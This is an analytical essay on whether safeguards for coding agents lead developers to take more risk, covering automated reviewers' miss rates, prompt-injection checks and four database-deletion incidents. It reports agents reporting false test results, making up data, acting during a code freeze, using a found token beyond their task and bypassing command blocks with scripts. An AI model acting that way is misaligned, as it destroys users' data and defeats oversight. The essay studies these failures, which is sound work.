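Other safeguards have had very different effects. For laws that require seat belts, Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers gave up little or none of the benefit. In a test-track experiment, drivers whose cars could accelerate faster accepted smaller gaps when pulling out in front of oncoming traffic, which used up 0.37 of the 0.50 seconds of extra margin the acceleration gave them. Over five years, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians per user at 400 painted pedestrian crossings as at 400 unpainted ones, apparently because the paint made people feel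 safer without making drivers more careful.

Research on bicycle helmets is also mixed, though most studies found no support for risk compensation. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had participants wear either a helmet or a baseball cap and told them it was just a mount for an eye tracker. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task in which it could not protect them. But a 2018 review covered 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour, of which 18 found no support for risk compensation, three gave mixed results and two supported it.

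### Why the full homeostasis claim fails

Risk homeostasis predicts that f will settle at about −1 for any safeguard that leaves people's target risk unchanged. Most of the values that Evans collected are far from −1. He adds that US road deaths per mile travelled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, a difference far too large to explain by a switch from miles to hours of travel.

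Supporters reply that deaths per person matter more, because people drive further when driving becomes safer. But US road deaths per person fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% over the following decade or so. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when it says people's target risk falls. This allowance shows a deeper weakness in the theory. If researchers can't measure target risk separately from the accident rate, they can explain any change in that rate as a change in the target.

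In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports a simulator study in which drivers overcompensated in some behaviours. That supports strong compensation in particular cases, but it doesn't show that a population returns to a fixed accident rate. Risk homeostasis is wrong as a general law. Partial compensation does happen, and its size has to be measured for each safeguard.

### Weaker passwords behind a fingerprint reader

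Computer security is a closer comparison to coding agents. In *Using Fingerprint Authentication to Reduce System Security*, Wimberly and Liebrock (2011) asked 96 volunteers at a US college to create two accounts, one protected by a password and the other by a password and a fingerprint reader. The volunteers divided $5 between the accounts. The researchers told them that hackers would attack both, and they could keep any money the hackers didn't take.

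On average, the passwords for the accounts with fingerprint readers would take about one three-thousandth as long to guess. Each random character from a standard keyboard makes a password about 95 times as hard to guess, so this was equivalent to losing a little less than two characters. The loss was larger among people who expected the fingerprint reader to provide good security.

This is good evidence that people put less effort into one protection when they can see another, but it doesn't show that the accounts were less secure overall, which depends on how hard the fingerprint reader was to defeat. Someone with limited patience for passwords might also sensibly save their stronger password for an account with no other protection. There were no real hackers, and most volunteers never returned for their $5, so they probably didn't care much about losing it.

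The question is harder to study outside the laboratory. *Risk homeostasis in information security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) discusses why the effect is difficult to confirm, especially under modern standards of research ethics. *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) tests a revised version of Wilde's theory, in which new security technology can sometimes make security worse. None of this work concerns developers who supervise a coding agent, and choosing a weaker password is different from leaving an agent to work alone.

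### Which safeguards are likely to invite more risk

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher Hedlund said that people are more likely to compensate for a safeguard when they know it exists, feel its effect, have a motive to change their behaviour, and have enough control to do so. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage drivers to go faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not. Evans likewise found no case in which road users measurably responded to a change they couldn't see.

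The conditions suggest different responses to four common safeguards for coding agents:

| Safeguard | Noticeable | Effect in a normal session | Motive to take more risk | Freedom to do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | Far fewer prompts | Saves time | Limited, unless the developer loosens the sandbox |
| Version control, such as Git | Yes | Edits are easy to undo | Agent can edit freely | Wide |
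| Backups | Barely, until something goes wrong | None | Weak | Wide |
| Automated review | Yes | Almost no prompts | Saves time and allows longer runs | Wide, unless an employer sets limits |

Backups should therefore lead developers to take the least extra risk, and automated review the most. Evans's findings support the prediction about backups. He saw little response to safeguards that only made crashes less deadly, and a backup likewise makes an accident less damaging without making it less likely.

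A sandbox is a special case because its limits hold even if the developer becomes less careful. Developers say they grant permissions more readily in isolated environments, which can be reasonable. But they may trust the sandbox for protection it doesn't provide, such as preventing the deletion of the project folder. They can make a similar mistake with version control, which can restore an edited file but can't undo the leak of a password.

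Enthusiasm mainly affects a developer's motive for taking more risk. Two developers with the same sandbox may feel equally safe, but the one who loves watching the agent work has more reason to start another session. Enthusiasm might then increase risk only after a safeguard has made the extra sessions feel acceptable. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy used stronger safeguards. That is some evidence against this explanation, but their survey couldn't show how developers' behaviour changed after they added a safeguard.

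The effect may also depend on whether developers choose the safeguard. The World Economic Forum describes a virtual-reality experiment in which roofers took 55% more risk when they wore full safety gear. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) argue that people take less extra risk when they feel they have chosen a precaution. They cite a study early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who wore masks outdoors, where no rule required it, also stayed farther from others. But people who volunteer for one precaution may be more careful to begin with. If choice matters, a developer who sets up her own sandbox should take less extra risk than one whose tool switched her to automated review by default.

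### How much extra use cancels the gain

Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm per unattended session by a share r, and the developer then runs k times as many such sessions. Her total harm, as a multiple of what it was before, is

**k × (1 − r)**

If r is 90% and she runs three times as many sessions, her total harm is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the old level, or 70% lower. In Evans's terms, f is about −0.22, because the extra sessions offset 20 of the 90 percentage points of harm reduction. She would need to run ten times as many sessions to cancel the whole reduction.

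When a safeguard covers only some dangers, a smaller increase in use is enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose half of a developer's expected loss comes from deleted files and half from leaked secrets. Backups that remove 90% of the loss from deleted files don't reduce the loss from leaked secrets, so her expected loss per session falls by only 45%. If she then ran three times as many sessions, her total expected loss would be 65% higher than before she had backups. Running about 1.8 times as many would be enough to cancel the benefit.

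The calculation also assumes that the extra sessions are as safe as the old ones. If she responds to the 90% safeguard by tripling her sessions and also giving the agent access to a database that doubles the loss from each accident, her total harm is 60% of the old level, not the 30% we would get by counting only the extra sessions.

Some compensation makes sense even for a careful person. Suppose she looks in on an unattended agent every x hours. Each look costs her a dollars, harm begins once every T hours on average, and it costs b dollars for each hour it goes unnoticed. On average it runs for half an interval before she sees it, so her cost per hour is

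**a ÷ x + b·x ÷ (2T)**

The best interval between checks is x = √(2aT ÷ b). If a safeguard makes harm ten times as rare, this interval grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, so the developer should check about a third as often. Losses from unnoticed harm then fall by 68%, instead of the 90% they would fall by if she kept checking as often as before. She gives up about a quarter of the benefit, even if she is neither careless nor fond of the agent. In a laboratory experiment where people watched a computer system for intrusions, they also monitored less well when security increased, but not by enough to cancel the benefit.

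### How automated review works

Automated review adds a safeguard and removes permission prompts at the same time, so some of the extra risk developers take is part of the product's design. Anthropic promotes Claude Code's auto mode partly as a way to leave the agent running for hours on large tasks.

In auto mode, most actions never reach the reviewing model. According to Anthropic's March article, Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without review. The reviewer judges the remaining actions, such as shell commands, by their likely effect and by whether the user authorised them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. Nor does it receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. A separate check scans these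 files and pages for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

The review has two stages, a quick one that leans towards blocking and a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the slower stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous overeager actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

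The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The careful reader in the invented example misses 20%, so she might gain or lose protection by switching. Anthropic describes the change as a big improvement over bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the reviewer with artificial cases. Improvements made in response cut the reviewer's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

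Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a similar order of checks, in which permitted commands run immediately, others run in a sandbox where possible, and a reviewing model judges the rest. This model can open project files, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. OpenAI uses a separate agent to judge Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it judges and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 7% figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it counts chats rather than actions. Gomes and McPeak write that the agent usually finds a safer way to continue after a block, but confirming this from the percentages would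 require the number of reviewed actions per chat. With ten reviewed actions per chat, about a third of chats would include a block, so most blocks would have to pass without an interruption. With two, about 8% of chats would include a block, and nearly every block could cause an interruption.

Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt may make drivers more careful by reminding them that they could crash. Permission prompts may do the same for developers, even when they approve nearly all of the prompts. If so, auto mode could also encourage compensation by removing that reminder, though no one seems to have tested whether prompts have this effect.

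### Safer sessions or different users

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate of harm was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

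If auto mode caused the whole difference, it would have cut harm per flagged session by 62%. But users chose their own mode, and developers who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions themselves. Suppose the mode makes no difference at all, and serious harm appears in 8% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of the others. If live systems account for 76% of the manual sessions and 20% of the auto mode sessions, the results are

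- manual approval: 0.76 × 8% + 0.24 × 1% ≈ 6.3%
- auto mode: 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.4%

These shares are invented, but they show that the published gap could arise even if auto mode had no effect. The comparison could also understate auto mode's benefit if the developers who turned it on early were unusually willing to take risks. Both biases are possible in studies of car safety features. German insurance data showed higher crash rates for cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers bought them. For electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, af Wahlberg and Dorn (2024) examined whether differences between drivers who chose it and those who didn't had exaggerated its measured benefits.

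Anthropic's percentages can't show the risk of an ordinary session, because they cover only flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose both modes produce 63 seriously harmful sessions per million, all of them flagged. If Anthropic's safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions per million but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions is again 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode.

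The finding that auto mode users merge about 25% more work has the same weakness. Productive developers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode, or developers may have adopted it during a busy period. Merged work also doesn't measure exposure. An agent might run unattended for three times as long to produce 25% more merged changes, or it might spend less time waiting. If the 62% reduction were real and applied to all sessions, 25% more sessions would leave total harm about 52% lower, while three times as many would leave it about 14% higher.

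Tests that ran each mode on the same cases, such as the experiment with 1,053 testers, don't have this selection problem. The prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs don't have it either. In those tests, switching from full access to Codex's version of Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which may perform differently. These results are better evidence that automated review stops dangerous actions. But the tests fixed the number of actions in advance, so they can't show whether developers respond by running the agent more.

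### Measuring exposure before and after

A study of risk compensation would have to follow the same developers for several weeks before and after they gained a safeguard. For each developer, it would record the number of sessions, the hours the agent worked unattended, the systems and passwords it could reach, the useful work completed, and every serious harm. People who didn't know whether the safeguard was in use would grade the harms. Researchers could then separate a fall in harm per hour from a rise in the number of hours.

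They would also need a comparison group, because agents improve and workloads change. Anthropic's August rollout provided a rough one, because auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team users while it was still optional for Enterprise users. If unattended hours rose faster in the first group while the defaults differed, the new default would be a likely reason. Switching randomly chosen accounts a month later than the others would be a better method.

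Such a study would need roughly 20 serious harms in the comparison group to distinguish a 70% fall in harm per developer from no change. At one harm per 1,000 sessions, that takes about 21,000 sessions, which 210 developers would complete in four weeks at five sessions a working day. Harms probably cluster among a few developers, so the study would have to be larger than this, but it should still be well within reach of a company with Anthropic's data.

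Researchers could test whether feeling protected leads developers to take more risk by giving all of them the same extra backups but telling only a random half. The backups would protect both groups equally, so any difference in how long developers left the agent unattended or how much access they gave it would come from knowing about the backups. If researchers also asked all the developers beforehand how much they liked the agent, the results could show whether enthusiasts responded more strongly than other developers with similar work.

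## What incident accounts show about prior confidence

No study appears to have recorded how much developers liked an agent before it damaged their work. The closest substitute is developers' public accounts of losing a database or a project. Four incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 show what some of these developers trusted and whether reading a prompt would have prevented the loss.

### Nine days on Replit

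Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business software community SaaStr, is the only one of the four whose feelings were recorded before the accident. In July 2025 he set out to build an app in 30 days on Replit, a platform that combines the code, the database and the coding agent. He began posting about it on 11 July, according to Gizmodo. "It's more addictive than any video game I've ever played," he wrote. Within days he planned to spend a lot of money on Replit, TechSpot reports.

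By day four the agent had started overwriting the app on its own. It also hid bugs, made up data and reported false test results, but Lemkin kept using it. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work over nine days. The agent then deleted the production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. This happened during what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Replit recovered it, according to an interview with its chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog.

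Lemkin's posts fit the idea that enthusiasm leads people to continue despite warning signs. He carried on after the agent had overwritten his app, which also looks like an early step in the normalization of deviance. But he was running a public experiment, so he may have continued because the agent's misbehavior gave him material to write about. The Stack points out that he didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was an overstatement for such a new project.

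His posts show delight, but they don't show that he thought a deletion was unlikely. The freeze suggests he saw at least some danger. He may also have felt protected by the vendor, since Replit's website called the product "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

### A deletion the developer approved

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In early 2026 he lost the database behind its courses while using Claude Code in bypass mode. He was working with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

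In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes a chain of small decisions:

1. He wanted a new site to share the cloud setup of the old one. Claude advised him to keep them apart, and he overruled it.
2. He was on a new laptop and had left the state file on his old one. With an empty list, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. While he was still wondering why, Claude was already creating them.
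3. He stopped it and asked it to delete the duplicates, with instructions not to touch production.
4. He copied over an archive that contained the real state file. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now included the live database. He didn't notice.
5. Claude suggested that `terraform destroy` would be quicker than deleting the duplicates one by one. He agreed.

At first he didn't panic, because Amazon's cloud service, AWS, backed up the database every night. But deleting the database had deleted those backups too, which he hadn't known could happen. AWS still held a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available.

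Press accounts simplify the incident. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. The missing file started the trouble, but by Grigorev's account it only produced duplicates. The database was deleted later, after the real state file had replaced the empty one and he had approved the command.

Grigorev's confidence was largely in himself. He teaches Terraform, and he says he knew the project well enough to change it if someone woke him at night. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought separate setups weren't worth the hassle or cost, so he rejected the agent's more cautious advice. But he also relied on the agent. A Hacker News thread, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), quotes him admitting that he had Claude Code run the plan and then apply it instead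 of reviewing it himself.

### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

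The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete production data. Similarly, an agent in Anthropic's incident log searched for other keys after it hit a login error.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token's broad access. Crane writes that Railway doesn't let customers limit a token to specific operations or environments, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab responds for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that this token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token the agent found gave it far more access than its task required.

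They also differ on the backups. Crane believed that the latest recoverable one was three months old, because Railway kept its backups in the volume the agent had deleted. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the newer backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. Railway recovered all the data. It took 30 minutes once its chief executive had spoken to Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, but by then PocketOS had been without it for more than 30 hours. (Leib also describes Cursor as Railway's product, but the two are separate companies.)

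The danger was documented. After another customer's deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted documentation stating that such a request "will permanently delete the volume and all its data" (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). But deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period, so a customer who knew the website could easily assume that the grace period applied to all deletions.

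Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model on the market and had written explicit safety rules for the project. "I thought we were protected," he told Leib. He described this confidence in his safeguards only after they had failed.

Crane also emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. But when a model explains an earlier action, it generates new text that may not describe what led to the action. The confession is better evidence that the agent had access to the rules than of why it broke them.

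### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In the least certain of the four accounts, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project on a Windows computer. The developer has since deleted the original Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The most detailed surviving version is SecurityLab's Russian news report *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), which notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

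The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or copy, of the project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote a new one to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and erased what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, 7,332 in the old copy and 48,218 in the project itself.

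The script also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyses stock options. This environment could well be the same mirror under another name. Neither report describes what the developer thought of Claude Code before the accident.

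### Where a prompt could have helped

| | Replit | Grigorev | PocketOS | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | Code and database on one platform | Live database, through Terraform | Production data, through a token it found | Live project, through 614 junctions |
| Permission prompts | Not reported; the freeze was an instruction | Off (bypass mode) | Not reported | Not reported |
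| Backups | Replit recovered the data | Went with the database; AWS restored a hidden copy | Seemed to go with the volume; Railway recovered the data | No current copy elsewhere; local history damaged |
| Confidence beforehand | Called the agent addictive, in posts at the time | Trusted his own Terraform skills, by his later account | Trusted the model and his safety rules, by his later account | Not reported |
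| Changes afterwards | Replit promised to keep the agent away from live systems | Deletion locks, independent backups, separate projects | Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours | Not reported |

Only Grigorev is known to have switched the prompts off, and this mattered early in the incident. With prompts on, Claude would probably have had to ask him before creating a hundred resources, when he was already puzzled by the number. He might have refused, found the missing file and had nothing to clean up.

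An approval prompt before the final command would probably not have prevented the loss. A reader commenting on alexeyondata, Grigorev's newsletter, asked whether the loss would still have happened with a check before deletions. Grigorev replied "Most likely", because he had seen the agent run `terraform destroy` and "was fine with it". He was mistaken about what the command would delete, and reading the command would not have corrected that.

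In the PocketOS incident, an approval prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete`, which should have alarmed anyone who had asked for a routine fix. But it would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who assumed the volume belonged to the test environment could still have approved the deletion. A token limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion even if no one was paying attention.

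An approval prompt would have been least useful to the developer who lost 48,218 files. It might have shown only a command to run a cleanup script, which was roughly what the job called for. Reading the whole script could have revealed the fault, but only to someone who remembered that the old copy was full of junctions.

Backups were a weakness in three of the four cases because they depended on what they were meant to protect. AWS deleted Grigorev's backups along with his database, Railway's backups seemed to be deleted with the volume, and the Git history was inside the project folder. In the invented example, an independent backup that cut the loss from $20,000 to $2,000 would save $18 a day, compared with $16 from reading the prompts carefully. The backup also works when the developer is tired or excited.

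### 290 reports of damaged files

A larger collection shows a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub issue trackers. In 158 reports, an agent caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw not shown to have caused damage. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

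User review failed in 105 reports, 36% of the total, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A working safeguard might have prevented that loss.

However, the researchers didn't name user review as a cause in the other 185 reports. Model errors contributed to 168 reports. Weaknesses in the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and enforces permissions, contributed to 218, about twice as many as user review did. In 77 reports, for example, the agent used shell commands to get around limits that applied only to its built-in tools.

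Automatic approval also isn't always the cause of a loss. Grigorev's accident would presumably count among the 80, yet he approved the destructive command himself. Prompts would therefore probably have prevented fewer than 80 of the 290 accidents, though better prompts might have prevented some of the 31 that involved an uninformative one.

Written instructions like Lemkin's freeze and Crane's safety rules fail fairly often. In 38 reports, the model did not follow an instruction it had received. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the text available to the model, which can happen when the harness compresses a long session to save space. Lemkin's case came after 100 hours of work, so this is a plausible explanation for it too, but nobody has confirmed it.

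Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back, but 40% of the study's cases with a known outcome involved a permanent loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a separate collection from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. The summary doesn't explain how Cyera found or chose the cases. The collection covers business AI systems in general, and some accidents may appear in both collections, so adding 188 to 290 would be a mistake. Cyera also sells a product called Agent Guardian and benefits from an alarming number. The cases are good evidence that agents can do harm without an attacker, but they help very little in estimating how often this happens.

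### What failures alone can't show

Working out whether automatic approval makes accidents more likely requires a count of the sessions that went well. Let s be the share of accidents that involved automatic approval, and b the share of all sessions that did. Compared with other sessions, the risk of an accident in a session with automatic approval is then

**[s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]**

In the study of 290 reports, s is 80 ÷ 290, or about 28%. Nobody knows b for the same tools and period, but Anthropic's February figures for new and experienced users suggest a range of roughly 20% to 40%. Within that range, automatic approval could have either raised or lowered the risk of an accident. If b was 20%, sessions with automatic approval had about 1.5 times the risk of other sessions, and if b was 40%, they had 0.57 times the risk.

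Even if all four of these developers had loved their agents beforehand, that would also be weak evidence that enthusiasm causes accidents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% of developers said agents made coding more enjoyable. If enjoyment had no effect on accidents, we would still expect about three of any four victims to enjoy using agents, and there would be a 27% chance that all four did (0.72⁴). Accidents also happen to people who are plainly thinking about the danger, such as the developer in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

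The reports are also a skewed sample of failures. A dramatic loss can get millions of views, while a developer who restores one file from Git has little reason to tell anyone. Tools that take bug reports on GitHub will be overrepresented, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't show which tool is more dangerous. Where this could be determined, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately. The true share is almost certainly lower, since people can't report a stolen password they don't know about.

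Hindsight makes prior confidence even harder to judge. Grigorev now calls himself overconfident, but if the right state file had been on his laptop, the same behaviour would have looked like skill. People also tend to describe incidents in ways that serve their own interests. Crane blamed two vendors and had contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's own safeguards. Grigorev's account is probably the most reliable about prior confidence, because it is embarrassing for someone who teaches Terraform.

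Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what developers posted about an agent in the weeks before an accident with posts from developers who used the same agent about as much, on similar systems, without an accident. If the developers who had accidents had been more enthusiastic, enthusiasm would be a plausible cause. Lemkin's posts could be used in such a study, but they cover a single case and have no comparison group.

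### Keeping the agent after an accident

At least three of the four developers kept using agents. "I'm still extremely bullish on AI," Crane told Leib a few days after losing his database, adding that he would use it every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". Grigorev doesn't want to go back to working by hand, because agents save him so much time.

Reports conflict on whether Lemkin gave up on Replit. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, wrote that he had vowed never to trust Replit's agent again, but SFist (2025) reported that he was still using Replit after what he called "mega improvements". He may have made the vow in anger and continued using Replit once it had made its fixes. SaaStr credited Replit for those fixes but still questioned whether people without a developer should build paid apps that hold customers' data.

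Enthusiasm can survive a serious accident, but there are more ordinary reasons to keep an agent. All three recovered their data, so the accidents did much less damage than they had feared. An agent that saves hours every week may be worth an occasional accident. Developers who gave up agents may also be less likely to give interviews about it, and it is not publicly known what the developer who lost 48,218 files did next.

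In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of an incident were more likely to approve actions without close review, so hearing such stories won't necessarily make other developers more careful. Grigorev did change his setup, mostly in ways that don't depend on his attention. He turned on two locks that prevent the deletion of his database and put the new site in its own Terraform project. A nightly job now copies the data to storage that Terraform doesn't control.

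He would rather limit what an agent can access than which commands it can run. He describes a post about a developer who had blocked Codex from using `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders, but the agent wrote a Python script that did the same thing. For anything serious, he thinks an agent shouldn't be able to reach the production database at all. Even so, he kept both of his sites in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. He thinks he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.
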